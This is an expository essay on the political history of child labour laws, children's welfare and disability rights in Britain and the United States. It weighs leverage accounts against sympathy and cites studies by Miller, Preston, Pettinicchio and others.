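Galor and Moav think that employers came to want poor children in school. As factory machinery grew more complicated, owners earned more if their workers could read, calculate and follow instructions. Each extra year of schooling adds less to a person's skill, so employers gained most when everybody had a little schooling. Poor families could not borrow to pay for it, and a single employer who paid might lose the educated workers to a rival. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, complained of this to a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s. Employers therefore had a reason to accept taxes for public schools.

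This theory predicts that education laws should follow industry's need for skill, and could come before workers have political power. The timing in England fits. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers dominated only 10 of the 90 classes, and a British juror reported that poor technical education was to blame. Parliament took responsibility for elementary schooling in 1870, before working-class voters became the majority in most industrial counties in 1884. Galor and Moav also found that MPs from counties whose industries used more skilled labour were more likely to vote for the Education Act of 1902, which created state secondary schools. This supports the theory, but skilled workers in those counties may also have wanted secondary schools for their own children, and many of them could vote by then.

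Galor and Moav's theory describes conditions that arose too late to explain the factory laws. In 1841 fewer than 5 percent of male workers in England had jobs that strictly required literacy, and by then Parliament had been restricting child labour for almost forty years. Galor and Moav attribute the education reforms of the 1830s to motives such as religion, social control and military efficiency. Their theory fits the later laws, which kept children out of work by sending them to school. When attendance became compulsory in 1880, the authorities began prosecuting nearly 100,000 truancy cases a year, which Doepke and Zilibotti say made truancy the second most common offence in the courts after drunkenness.

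Employers who want skilled workers have no reason to protect a child who will never be able to work. If these employers had been the main force behind children's protection, that protection should have excluded severely disabled children.

### Whether the British laws worked

All these theories assume that the laws changed something. Nardinelli doubted that the early Factory Acts changed much. He argued that children's employment in textile mills was already falling before 1833, mainly because of higher incomes and better machinery, and that the Acts only added to the decline. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, also found that children's share of jobs in English cotton mills had fallen significantly before the Acts had any force. The first mills had relied on children because adults who had never worked in a factory were not very good at mill work. A generation later,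 owners could hire adults who had grown up in the mills.

The factory inspectors' figures nevertheless show a sudden drop in child employment just after enforcement began. Inspectors began enforcing the 1833 Act only after their 1835 census. Between then and 1838, the number of textile workers under 13 fell from 56,000 to 33,000, and their share of the workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 percent. Machinery and incomes rarely change fast enough to cause such a drop in three years. But employers and parents now had a reason to lie about children's ages, so some of the children missing from the count may still have been working.

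You and Tertzakian tested another source, the 1851 census, by looking up children listed in the age certificates and school registers of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire. The census had missed about a third of the factory jobs held by children aged 8 to 12. After correcting for this in cotton alone, they estimate that 58,000 children under 13 worked in textiles in 1851. If the census was equally inaccurate for wool, silk and other textiles, their estimate rises to 72,000. They conclude that the Act did not cause the immediate collapse in the inspectors' figures.

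The decline between 1835 and 1838 was probably smaller than Nardinelli believed, but a census total for 1851 cannot show how large it was. The industry grew after 1838, and Parliament lowered the minimum age from nine to eight in 1844. The census also recorded people's occupations wherever they worked, while the inspectors counted only people in factories.

A count of child workers also does not show how their hours changed after the 1844 Act, which limited those under 13 to half-days and sent them to school. At Quarry Bank in the spring of 1851, 36 of the 406 workers were these "half-timers". They were still child labourers, but a half-day in the mill with school afterwards was much better than the fifteen-hour days Joseph Habergam had described. If other mills also kept to the limits, the Acts did a lot for children whom the statistics record simply as employed.

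Researchers disagree about how well the laws were enforced. Tuttle thinks fines were too small and inspection too lax to deter many employers or families. Doepke and Zilibotti cite research showing that inspectors had many firms prosecuted and convicted from 1834 onwards. Families seem to have taken the law seriously by the 1870s. An Act of 1874 raised the minimum age from eight to ten, but exempted children who started work before 1875. According to Nardinelli, many families sent children into the mills early to qualify for the exemption.

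### Moehling, and Feigenbaum and Russo

American states adopted minimum working ages at different times, which makes the effects of these laws easier to isolate. *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor* (Moehling, 1999) uses the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to study minimum age laws for factory work. The invented numbers below illustrate the method for a minimum age of 14.

| | 13-year-olds at work | 14-year-olds at work |
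|---|---|---|
| States that adopt the law | 20 percent before, 10 after | 30 percent before, 24 after |
| States that do not | 20 percent before, 15 after | 30 percent before, 26 after |

In states with the law, work fell by 10 percentage points among 13-year-olds and by 6 among 14-year-olds, whom the law did not cover. The decline was therefore 4 points larger among the younger children. In states without the law, it was 1 point larger. Subtracting that 1 point from the 4 leaves 3 points of the 10-point decline as the effect of the law. Economists call this method a triple difference because it compares years, states and ages.

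The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an occupation fell by more than three-quarters between 1880 and 1930. Moehling concluded that minimum age laws contributed relatively little to this decline.

Doepke and Zilibotti object that the method can miss most of a law's effect. In their model, parents who expect a ban have fewer children and send them to school before it passes, so a before-and-after comparison misses part of the law's effect. In their simulation, 60 to 80 percent of children would have kept working without the ban. That figure depends on their assumptions, but the general point is fair. The triple difference also leaves out any effect on 14-year-olds. If factory owners stopped hiring young teenagers because of the law, work would fall at both ages, and the estimate would include neither decline.

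*The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, by Feigenbaum and Russo, used the complete censuses of 1880, 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1930 and found that the laws had large effects. They reduced work about equally among boys and girls. They made a difference in cities, especially the largest ones, but not in the countryside. They affected the children of immigrants more than other children, and had a particularly strong effect on children whose parents worked in manufacturing and textiles. They had little effect on whether Black children worked. Another version of the study, *Regulating Child Labor* (Russo and Feigenbaum 2020), describes rural white children and Black children as groups the reformers had not explicitly targeted.

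The complete records improve on the samples that earlier researchers had to use. In a state with 20,000 13-year-olds, 5 percent of them working in factories, a one-percent sample would include about 200 13-year-olds and only ten factory workers. A chance difference of two or three workers could hide a real effect or create a false one. A national average can also hide a large effect in Chicago or New York, because many working children lived on farms that the laws did not cover.

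Moehling's data end in 1910, when many states had a child labour law but could not enforce it well. Inspectors often had no way to prove a child's age. The economist Sonja Fagernäs found that between 1910 and 1930, underage work fell significantly further in states that backed their child labour laws with compulsory birth registration. In *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, Lleras-Muney found that one more year of legally required schooling raised education by about 5 percent among people who turned 14 between 1915 and 1939. American laws probably did little at first, and a good deal more once states could check ages and send inspectors to the workplaces the laws covered.

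### Who bore the burden

If a legislature bans child labour after machines have made children unprofitable to hire, neither employers nor parents lose much by obeying. We can therefore learn little from such a law about how much anyone was willing to sacrifice for children.

In both Britain and the United States, some child labour laws were weakest where employers most wanted child workers, as the leverage account predicts. Silk mills employed the highest proportion of children in the British textile industry, and Parliament exempted the mills from most of the child labour rules in the 1833 Act. American legislators left out farms, where most working children were.

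But a law can also have little effect because people evade it. In that case, child labour may still have been profitable, and the legislature failed to fund inspection. This also suggests that the legislature had limited concern for children, but it isn't evidence that reformers such as Altenstein, who asked for enforcement and did not get it, were insincere.

Small effects are an equal problem for the self-interest theories. Steam-mill owners could profit from the 1833 Act only if it hampered their rivals, and adult workers could gain higher wages only if children left the mills. People may support a law that later disappoints them, but an interest group that got nothing from the first Act had little reason to campaign for the next one. Anyone who thinks the laws were ineffective therefore has to explain why people fought over them for decades.

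Feigenbaum and Russo's results suggest that the American laws did impose real losses, at least in the cities. The losses fell heavily on immigrant families, who gave up wages they often needed. Middle-class voters who supported the laws may have been genuinely concerned for the children, but they gave up very little, so the laws are weak evidence of what they would have sacrificed themselves.

### Child labour since 2020

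The International Labour Organization and UNICEF estimated in 2025 that 138 million children were in child labour in 2024, down from 160 million in 2020. About 54 million of the 138 million did hazardous work. Agriculture, which the early laws left out, accounted for 61 percent of child labour in 2024. Much of this work is done on family farms, where no employer is hiring children in place of adults and an inspector would have to act against the parents.

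Some American states have recently loosened their child labour rules. In 2023 Arkansas stopped requiring children under 16 to get a state permit before taking a job, and Iowa let 14- and 15-year-olds work later in the evening. Restaurants and other employers that were short of staff supported such changes. Other states tightened their rules, including Illinois in 2024. In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, support for a ban grows once it is in place, and nobody repeals it. The changes in Arkansas and Iowa do not directly contradict this, since neither state reopened its factories to young children, but they suggest that protection for teenagers, who are more useful to employers, is easier to reverse.

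## Children's rights after children stopped earning

The sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that American children gained protection as they stopped earning, the opposite of what we would expect if people protected others for the work they do. In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), she argued that between the 1870s and the 1930s children became economically useless to their parents and emotionally priceless. Much of her evidence concerned the monetary value adults placed on children.

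### Insurance, damages and adoption

In 1875 Prudential began insuring the lives of working-class children under ten for a few cents a week. Families took out the policies to make up for lost wages if a child died, according to The Society Pages, and reformers complained that this gave parents a reason to let children die. Insurers answered that parents wanted money for a decent funeral. By 1902 American companies were insuring about three million children. Families kept buying the policies after their children stopped earning wages, which suggests that the insurers were at least partly right.

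American courts used to set damages for a child's death at the wages the child would have earned before adulthood, minus the expense of raising the child. In 1896 the parents of a two-year-old boy sued a Georgia railroad over his death. They said his errands and help with a younger child had been worth two dollars a month, but the court ruled that he was too young to earn anything and awarded only burial expenses. The law changed slowly. Michigan's Supreme Court abandoned the wage rule only in 1960, more than twenty years after the federal ban on child labour. In 1979 a New York jury awarded $750,000 to the parents of a three-year-old who had died of a fluoride overdose at a dental clinic. Under the old rule, they would have received nothing for lost wages, because raising him would have cost more than he earned.

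Adoption changed in the same direction. In the 1870s a mother with an unwanted baby paid a "baby farmer" about ten dollars to take it, while foster families asked for boys over ten who could work. By the 1930s some couples were paying $1,000 or more for a baby, and many wanted a girl with blue eyes. *The family is priceless* (Lazarus, 2009) describes Zelizer's wider conclusion that people came to see the family as sacred and outside the economy, even though the sums of money in adoption rose over the same period.

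This is good evidence against the view that children gained protection through the leverage their labour gave them. It is weaker evidence of moral inclusion, because all these sums measure what children were worth to adults. Parents received the damages, and couples who adopted a pretty baby gained a joy that an older or disabled orphan was less able to offer them.

A rival explanation is that parents had fewer children and invested more in each. White American women had about seven children on average in 1800 and half as many in 1900. The economist Gary Becker and his followers pointed out that raising spending per child costs more in larger families. Spending another $100 on each child costs $300 with three children and $100 with one, so small families can afford to spend much more per child. Doepke and Zilibotti's model explains support for child labour bans by a similar choice between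 having more children and investing more in each. On this view, parents in 1800 could have cared about their children just as much as parents in 1900 did.

Zelizer thought beliefs had an independent influence, since reformers spent decades arguing with working-class parents about what children were for. A review in Chronicles praises her for this but criticizes her for neglecting the religious teachings behind many reformers' views. Falling family size and changing beliefs probably both contributed, and the evidence from insurance and adoption does not separate their effects very well. But while having a small family gives parents a reason to spend more on their own children, it does not obviously give them a reason to stop other parents from beating their children.

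### Laws against cruelty

In 1874 Etta Wheeler, a church worker in New York, heard about a ten-year-old girl named Mary Ellen Wilson whose foster mother, Mary Connolly, kept her indoors and beat her almost every day. The police wanted proof, and charities told Wheeler that they had no legal right to take the girl. Wheeler went to Henry Bergh, the founder of the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Bergh's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, used an ordinary legal procedure to bring Mary Ellen before a judge. The popular story that he rescued her by arguing that she was an animal is false. Mary Ellen described the beatings in court, and Connolly went to prison for a year for assault.

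Assault law already covered Mary Ellen, but nobody was responsible for enforcing it on her behalf. Bergh and Gerry therefore helped found the New York Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, the first of its kind. The city had had a similar society for animals since 1866. In Britain, the society for animals came sixty years before the one for children. This order is hard to explain on the leverage account, since animals have even less leverage than children and will never grow up to vote.

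Benjamin Waugh, a Congregational minister, led the campaign for Britain's 1889 law against cruelty to children, who had no part in making it. The law made it a crime for anyone in charge of a boy under 14 or a girl under 16 to ill-treat, neglect or abandon the child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering. Magistrates could authorise the police to enter a home, and courts could place the child with a relative or another suitable person. Courts could also hear a young child's evidence without an oath.

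By 1889 most British men, but no women, could vote in parliamentary elections. Many voters were therefore fathers who could be imprisoned under the new law, which makes it hard to describe them as their children's proxies in this case. Reformers did have some self-interest, because they feared that neglected children would become criminals. Inspectors also mostly visited poor homes, so the middle-class people who paid for the campaign gave up little of their own freedom.

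### Declarations and the Convention

Eglantyne Jebb, an English reformer with no children, helped found the Save the Children Fund in 1919 to feed children in Germany and Austria, which the Allies were still blockading. A court fined her five pounds over a leaflet about starving Austrian children. Her work is a clear case of concern for children without leverage, because they belonged to a defeated enemy and could do nothing for British donors. Many people in Britain thought that feeding them was disloyal.

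Jebb then wrote the Declaration of the Rights of the Child, a list of five short points that the League of Nations adopted in 1924. Hungry children must be fed, sick ones nursed, "backward" ones helped and orphans sheltered, and children must be the first to receive relief in a disaster. The last point was that children should grow up knowing that they must use their talents to serve other people. So even Jebb expected something from children in return, although she did not make help depend on it. The Declaration was not legally binding, and governments gave up very little by adopting it.

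In 1978 Poland proposed a binding treaty on children's rights. Government delegates spent ten years drafting it, with a lot of advice from charities, and the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1989. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it. Article 12 gives children a right to express their views on matters that affect them, and adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity. The drafters were adults, whereas disabled people had a much larger part in writing their own convention, which the UN adopted in 2006.

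### Bans on hitting children

Sweden banned all corporal punishment of children in 1979, including by parents. Parliament passed the law by 259 votes to 6, although about half of Swedes had thought such punishment necessary in the mid-1960s. The ban carried no penalty of its own. The government explained it on milk cartons so that parents and children would talk about it at breakfast.

Other countries followed slowly at first. *Global progress towards prohibiting all corporal punishment* (2014), by the Global Initiative to End All Corporal Punishment of Children, listed 43 states with a full ban. End Corporal Punishment now lists 70, including Thailand, the Czech Republic and Switzerland, which joined in 2025. Only 15 percent of the world's children live in these states, because most of the largest countries have no full ban. WHO's *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026) estimates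 that adults physically punish 1.2 billion children at home each year.

Parents who support a ban on corporal punishment restrict themselves and get nothing obvious in return. Governments may gain some standing abroad, since UN and European bodies press them to act, but that leaves unexplained why those bodies care. The bans are therefore decent evidence of concern for children, though they require little sacrifice. A law without penalties restricts parents less than the vote in Sweden might suggest.

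### Women's votes and child survival

Not having a vote seems to matter most in decisions about spending. In American cities in 1900, one child in five died before the age of five. Much of what could have saved them was simple, such as boiling milk and washing hands, but teaching it took money.

Miller (2008), in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, used the fact that American states gave women the vote at different times. By 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment extended it to the whole country, 29 of the 48 states had already given women at least a partial vote. Miller compared these dates with state death records from 1900 to 1936. Leaving out some controls, he estimated this equation for each age group:

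ln(*deaths*) = *βv* + state effect + year effect + state trend

Here *v* is 1 if women in that state could vote in that year and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole country at once. The trend allows for deaths falling at a different steady rate in each state. *β* measures the sudden change in deaths that came with women's votes. A *β* of −0.1 means about 10 percent fewer deaths.

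Miller found that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 a year nationwide. Legislators began voting differently almost at once, and local spending on public health rose by about 35 percent. Much of the money went to door-to-door hygiene campaigns. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), an earlier draft, reports that diphtheria deaths fell by 24 percent and meningitis deaths by 23 percent, while adult deaths did not change. Babies under one did not benefit either, which Miller attributes to the poor state of obstetrics.

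Miller gives two good reasons to think that women's suffrage itself saved the children, rather than a shift in attitudes that also led states to give women the vote. Child deaths were not falling unusually fast just before the suffrage laws, and the effect was no different in states that had refused women the vote until the Amendment imposed it on them.

Women acted on children's behalf here, and their new leverage as voters explains when the money arrived, but not why they wanted to spend it on children's health. Many were mothers with a stake in the result, but women's clubs had campaigned for other people's children for years before women could vote. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, infant-health campaigners also helped create the Children's Bureau when most American women had no vote.

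Congress went further in 1921 with the Sheppard-Towner Act, which paid for clinics and health visits for mothers and babies. Its members feared that women, who had just gained the vote nationwide, would punish them at the polls if they refused. Women did not vote as a bloc, the American Medical Association opposed the programme, and Congress let the programme lapse in 1929. Morgan-Collins (2018) also notes that some of the early spending gains after suffrage did not last. The broad leverage account predicts this pattern, since the money came when politicians feared women's votes and stopped when they no longer did.

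Later studies mostly agree that children benefit when the adults who act for them gain political power. Giving Compass describes research finding that women's suffrage raised local education spending by an average of 9 percent across about 500 cities. *Political Power and Mortality* found that deaths among children under five fell after Congress removed voting barriers for non-white Americans in 1975. But deaths among white people and older non-white men rose, and changes in material conditions could not explain the pattern, so this case is weaker evidence about spending.

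In his draft, Miller attributes nearly 10 percent of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930 to women's suffrage, so by his estimate most of the fall had other causes.

### Children and the elderly

The demographer Samuel Preston compared children and the elderly, two groups that depend on others but of which only the elderly can vote. In *Children and the Elderly*, Preston (1984) found that poverty had risen among American children and fallen among the elderly. In 1970 about 16 percent of children under 14 were poor, against 25 percent of the elderly. By 1982 the figures were about 23 and 15 percent. One might have expected each child to get more and each old person less, because between 1960 and the early 1980s the number of children under 15 fell by 7 percent and the number of people over 65 rose by more than half.

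This is a problem for the theory that smaller families explain children's better treatment, at least outside the home. Treatment inside the home is also a problem for the theory, because many fathers had left. Preston calculated that the growing share of families headed by women accounted for 44 percent of the rise in the child poverty rate.

His political explanation was that old people have three groups of self-interested supporters: themselves, working-age people who would otherwise have to support their parents, and working-age people who expect to grow old. Children have only their parents. "Children don't vote", he wrote, and adults do not vote on behalf of their own childhood because it is over. In the 1982 elections, people living with a child cast only 38 percent of the votes. When a poll asked about raising taxes for local schools, people under 50 were evenly divided, while those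 aged 50 and over opposed it by 62 percent to 28.

Smetters (2026) makes a similar argument in *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age*, using a model of pensions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose everyone pays 100 as a young worker and 100 in middle age, then receives 200 when old, and that savings grow by half between stages. A young worker who saved the money instead would end up with 100 × 1.5² + 100 × 1.5 = 375, so he votes against the pension. A middle-aged worker cannot recover his first payment, and his second would grow to only 150, so he votes to keep a pension that will pay him 200. Middle-aged and old voters together form a majority. A programme for children has no such majority because no voter will be a child again.

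The gap in American spending depends on what one counts. Smetters puts everyone under 26 in the youngest group. Conversable Economist's *How Federal Spending is Distributed to the Elderly, Working Age, and Children* (2026) notes that adding refundable tax credits would raise the figure for children. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *How Much Government Spending Goes to Children* and Route Fifty's *Federal Spending on Kids Falls, as More Dollars Flow Toward Older Adults* (2019) give federal figures for children alone. America Magazine adds state and local spending, which pays for most schooling.

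| Year | Spending counted | Per child or young person | Per older person | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Federal | $292 | $4,362 | 14.9 | Route Fifty |
| 2018 | Federal | $4,877 | $29,297 | 6.0 | Route Fifty |
| 2024 | Federal | $6,860 | $40,050 | 5.8 | Peter G. Peterson Foundation |
| 2025 | Federal, young people up to 25 | $4,300 | $43,700 | 10.2 | Smetters |
| 2016 | All levels of government | $14,389 | $32,146 | 2.2 | America Magazine |

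### Whether children are protected, and how much they get

Legislatures passed the cruelty laws and the bans on hitting without pressure from children, and often against the wishes of parents. But public health spending rose when mothers gained the vote. This suggests that children's lack of a vote affects how much governments spend on them more than whether the law protects them.

Miller's study is the best evidence for the claim about amounts. The comparison with the elderly is much weaker than it looks. The Economic Policy Institute's *Kids vs. seniors* objects that workers pay for their Social Security pensions through contributions, and that families still pay most of the cost of raising children. Isaacs (2009), in *How Much Do We Spend on Children and the Elderly*, found that governments spent $8,942 per child and $21,904 per elderly person in 2004, and that parents supplied 50 to 60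 percent of the total investment in children. If public money made up the rest, the total was roughly $18,000 to $22,000 per child. Counting parents' spending therefore closes much of the gap, though not all of it, because old people also have savings.

The trend also doesn't fit a simple theory of voting power. Preston cited research in which total public spending per head was three times as high for the elderly as for children in both 1960 and 1979. By 2016 the ratio had fallen to 2.2, even though the electorate had grown older. And elderly people with advanced dementia, who may never vote again, keep the same right to Medicare as those who vote regularly.

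Votes may matter more for how secure the money is. Brookings' *Do Budget Commitments to the Old Shortchange the Young* explains that most spending on the elderly follows formulas that raise it with prices or medical costs. Much of the extra money for children in 2021 came from temporary pandemic programmes. According to First Focus, children's share of federal spending fell from 11.98 percent that year to 8.57 percent in 2025. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, spending on the elderly is closer to a lasting commitment than the extra money for children was, because Congress could stop the latter.

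Children's basic protection is also incomplete. Michigan Public (2026) reports that 15 American states still allow corporal punishment in schools, and that schools recorded almost 32,000 cases in the 2021–22 school year. In those states a teacher may legally paddle a pupil but not a colleague. Banning corporal punishment would cost taxpayers almost nothing, so a shortage of money cannot explain the difference. The adults who would normally speak for children often want to keep the right to hit them.

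## How disability protections were won

Unlike children, many disabled adults can vote and organise, but people with profound intellectual disabilities cannot. If disability rights were won through bargaining power, we would expect the people who could organise to have won theirs first, and the rest to have got less, or got it only through relatives. The United States is a good test of this because its first civil rights law for disabled people and its national guarantee of schooling for every disabled child came only two years apart.

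### Veterans, workers and everyone else

The American government helped disabled soldiers long before it did much for other disabled people. It paid pensions after the Civil War and began training wounded veterans for new jobs in 1918. This repaid them for their service, the same kind of debt that Gauthier accepted toward the old. The government also had a practical reason, since young men are more willing to join an army that looks after its wounded, but neither reason applies to people born disabled.

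The first federal programme for disabled civilians, set up in 1920, trained them for work. A 1936 law helped blind people run vending stands in government buildings. Cash benefits were more controversial. In the 1940s an insurance company warned that they would destroy the incentive to work, and the American Medical Association feared they would lead to state medicine. When Congress added disability insurance to Social Security in 1956, workers had to pay contributions to qualify. Adults disabled since childhood could claim only if a parent had contributed and had since retired or died. In 1972 Congress guaranteed disabled people a minimum income, whether or not they or a parent had contributed.

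This order mostly fits reciprocity, since soldiers came first and people who had never worked came near the end. But in 1950 the federal government began sharing the cost of state aid to poor people who were permanently and totally disabled, six years before it began insuring workers against disability.

### Section 504

In 1972 Senator Hubert Humphrey and Representative Charles Vanik tried and failed to add disability to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. According to Corada's *Equality of Opportunity*, a history of the Americans with Disabilities Act, they had no group of constituents backing them, and supporters of the 1964 Act feared that adding another group would weaken it.

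Congressional staff then put similar words into a bill renewing the job-training programme, apparently because they worried that employers would refuse to hire the disabled people it trained. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars any programme that receives federal money from discriminating against an "otherwise qualified" person "solely by reason of his handicap". Nobody had asked for the provision at the hearings, and no member of Congress mentioned it in the floor debate. President Nixon vetoed the bill twice because of its cost, but did not object to Section 504.

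In *From the Government to the Streets* (2012), the sociologist David Pettinicchio argued that policy entrepreneurs in Congress and the civil service created disability rights before any mass movement pressed them to. He assembled records of more than 800 disability organisations, 1,275 congressional hearings and over 300 laws from 1961 to 2006, and searched four newspapers for protests. He found 179 protests. Only six came before the fight over the Rehabilitation Act, and those were about cuts to wages, schooling and welfare. Protests averaged 0.6 a year up to 1971, five a year in the 1970s and 6.5 a year between 1980 and 1992.

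Pettinicchio also tested what predicted the number of hearings in a year. Greater public concern about civil rights or welfare was not associated with more hearings, and in some tests it was associated with fewer. Each additional committee that took up disability was associated with about three more hearings. That last result is weaker than it looks because committees hold the hearings, so the two numbers would tend to rise together whatever the cause. He also had to use polls on broader subjects because nobody had regularly polled the public about disability. The dates of the protests are better evidence for his argument than these tests.

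Newspapers miss small protests, though, and groups can press legislators without demonstrating. Scotch (1989), in *Politics and Policy in the History of the Disability Rights Movement*, reports that the main lobbyists involved in drafting the 1973 Act represented service providers, particularly rehabilitation counsellors, who stood to gain from bigger budgets. But these lobbyists wanted more services, and Pettinicchio describes the established organisations as an obstacle to a law about rights.

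Scotch also dates the start of the movement earlier, before the Act passed. Judy Heumann, who had been paralysed by polio, sued in 1970 after she was refused a teaching certificate, and started Disabled in Action with friends from summer camps for disabled children. By the spring of 1972 the group had 1,500 members in several cities, and that year it blocked traffic outside Nixon's New York campaign headquarters. But Scotch agrees with Pettinicchio that the movement had little to do with Section 504, because its members cared more about benefits and about services for severely disabled people.

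Some of the policy entrepreneurs were ambitious as well as sympathetic. Mario Biaggi, a new congressman from New York with no record on transport, won an amendment in 1970 declaring that disabled people had the same right as others to use public transport. His assistant later said that Biaggi had been looking for a cause to champion. His self-interest didn't depend on disabled people having any power, because a politician can make his name with a cause that other people think is good.

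### The 1977 sit-ins

Section 504 had little effect until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued regulations explaining what counted as discrimination. Three administrations delayed the regulations. Jim Cherry, a lawyer with a degenerative muscle disease, sued the department, and in July 1976 a federal court ordered it to issue the regulations. When Joseph Califano took over the department in January 1977, they were still unsigned. He worried about the costs, did not want to cover drug and alcohol abusers, and proposed less extensive changes to buildings.

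On 5 April protesters gathered at the department's headquarters and at nine regional offices. In Washington about fifty people occupied the waiting room outside Califano's office. Guards ripped out the telephones when the protesters tried to order food, and at first kept one leader from fetching his heart medicine. The Washington group left the next day. In San Francisco more than a hundred people stayed, including some who needed catheters or personal attendants. The Black Panthers brought them an Easter dinner, and a gay activist group smuggled in walkie-talkies. Califano signed the regulations unchanged on 28 April.

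Corada argues that Califano would have had to sign the regulations eventually, but that the protests made it extremely difficult for him to weaken the text first. This is probably right, and it is a narrower claim than the popular one that the sit-ins won the regulations. On this reading, the protesters' leverage preserved the strength of a right that Congress had created without them. Pettinicchio also reports that two of the officials responsible for the regulations had encouraged demonstrations against their own department in 1976.

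The protesters' leverage depended on public sympathy. They could not stop production anywhere, and the police could have carried them out. "When you put the pressure on, you embarrass politicians", said Phyllis Rubenfeld, later a president of the coalition that organised the sit-ins. But pictures of officers dragging people from wheelchairs embarrass a politician only if voters mind. The tactic would have done much less for a group that the public disliked. Drug and alcohol abusers benefited from it only because the protesters insisted that the text be signed as it stood.

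### The Americans with Disabilities Act

Scotch estimated in 1989 that fewer than 100,000 disabled people belonged to rights organisations and perhaps a few thousand were regularly active. Politicians did not have to consider a disabled vote as they did the elderly vote. Federal grants had paid for much of the movement's growth, and it struggled when the Reagan administration cut them. The administration also dropped a requirement that all newly bought buses be accessible to wheelchairs. The modest version of the leverage account predicts these setbacks, because officials had given disabled people rights they were not yet strong enough to defend.

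The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended the ban on discrimination to private employers and businesses. Its first draft came from Republicans on the National Council on the Handicapped, a small federal agency, and would have required almost everything to be accessible within two years. By then the movement had experienced lobbyists, and wheelchair users had spent years blocking inaccessible buses. The lobbyists helped produce a weaker bill because they feared the first draft would cost too much to pass. The House passed the Act by 403 to 20.

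President George H. W. Bush had several reasons to sign the Americans with Disabilities Act. He had lost a daughter to leukaemia, his party hoped that jobs would get disabled people off welfare, and politicians had begun to see disabled people as voters worth courting. The law fits the leverage account better than Section 504 does, although it was also proposed from inside the government.

The Act cost Congress little because others had to pay for most of what it required. Pettinicchio thinks such "unfunded mandates" help explain why American legislators promised disability rights so readily. Employers then fought the Act successfully in court. By the figures Pettinicchio cites, judges dismissed about 80 percent of job discrimination cases without a trial, and employers won 94 percent of the rest. Workers won about one case in eighty, not counting settlements. In 1999 the Supreme Court narrowed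 the law further by ruling that people who could correct their impairment, for example with medicine, might not count as disabled. Congress reversed this in 2008. The lopsided vote of 1990 is good evidence that legislators approved of disability rights, but not of how much they would have given up for them.

### Sponsors with disabled relatives

Pettinicchio says in *Politics of Empowerment* that disability rights began as an "elite-driven movement", and many in this elite had personal experience of disability. Humphrey's granddaughter had Down's syndrome, and a school had not wanted to enrol her. Senator E. L. Bartlett of Alaska introduced a 1968 law on access to federal buildings after his aide Hugh Gallagher, who used a wheelchair, could not get into the National Gallery. Representative Tony Coelho, a main sponsor of the Americans with Disabilities Act, had epilepsy.

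Coelho was disabled himself and had a vote in Congress, so he counts as leverage even on the strict definition. Humphrey's case involves both leverage and sympathy. He presumably cared because he loved his granddaughter, and his Senate seat let him act on that concern. But his love for her does not explain why he wanted a general law, since a senator could have found one girl a good school without changing anything for strangers. Her rejection seems to have taught him what happened to other families, and he generalized from her case to theirs.

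Having disabled relatives also doesn't explain why politicians acted when they did. Politicians of every earlier generation had disabled relatives, and Franklin Roosevelt could not walk unaided, but the New Deal contained no civil rights law for disabled people. Humphrey and his colleagues had just spent a decade working on racial discrimination, which gave them the idea and the wording for such a law.

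Disability occurs in rich and poor families alike, so many powerful people have disabled relatives. They are much less likely to have a close relative who picks crops for a living, and the child labour laws left farm children out for decades. This suggests a limit to the role of sympathy, since a group that never appears in powerful families would have to gain attention in some other way.

### Parents, Willowbrook and the right to schooling

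Section 504 protects people who are "otherwise qualified", so it is most useful to those who can do a job or follow a course once an obstacle is gone. It offers little in the labour market to people who will never work. Parents were the main campaigners for people with severe intellectual disabilities.

Doctors in the 1940s often told parents to put children with intellectual disabilities in an institution and forget them, and many states allowed doctors to sterilise residents by force. In 1950 parents formed a national association, now called The Arc. One founder, Elizabeth Boggs, had a son with a severe intellectual disability. In 1961 President Kennedy, whose sister Rosemary had an intellectual disability, appointed Boggs to a panel that advised him on policy. These parents acted as proxies for their children. They had votes, some had influential friends, and they stood to gain themselves,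 because a mother whose child had no school could hardly take a job.

Some people in institutions had no such proxy. Willowbrook State School in New York was built for about 4,000 people and held over 6,000 at its most crowded. The school dismissed a doctor for helping parents organise, and in January 1972 the doctor let in a television reporter, Geraldo Rivera. Viewers saw naked children lying on the floor in their own filth. Parents and civil liberties lawyers sued two months later, and in 1975 the state agreed to improve conditions and move most residents into small homes. Willowbrook closed in 1987.

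The parents who sued had a stake in the result, but their class action covered every resident, including those nobody visited. The horrified viewers had nothing to gain from any of the residents. The residents' condition had hardly changed since Senator Robert Kennedy called the place a "snake pit" in 1965, but millions of people had now seen it. This fits the prediction that protection follows knowledge of suffering.

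Pennsylvania's parents had already gone to court over schooling. State law let schools turn away any child whom a psychologist certified as uneducable. In *PARC v. Pennsylvania*, filed in 1971, the parents' experts testified that every such child could benefit from education. They said most could learn to support themselves and the remaining few could learn some self-care. Taxpayers had a selfish reason to educate the first group but not the second, yet the state settled on terms that covered every child with an intellectual disability between the ages of 6 and 21.

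Parents elsewhere brought similar suits, and states facing court orders wanted federal money to help them comply. In 1975 Congress passed the Education for All Handicapped Children Act, which guaranteed disabled children a free and appropriate public education. According to Scotch, organisations of parents and service providers did more to promote the act than the disability rights movement, which still had little presence in Washington. The broad leverage account explains much of this, since parents, providers and states all had something to gain.

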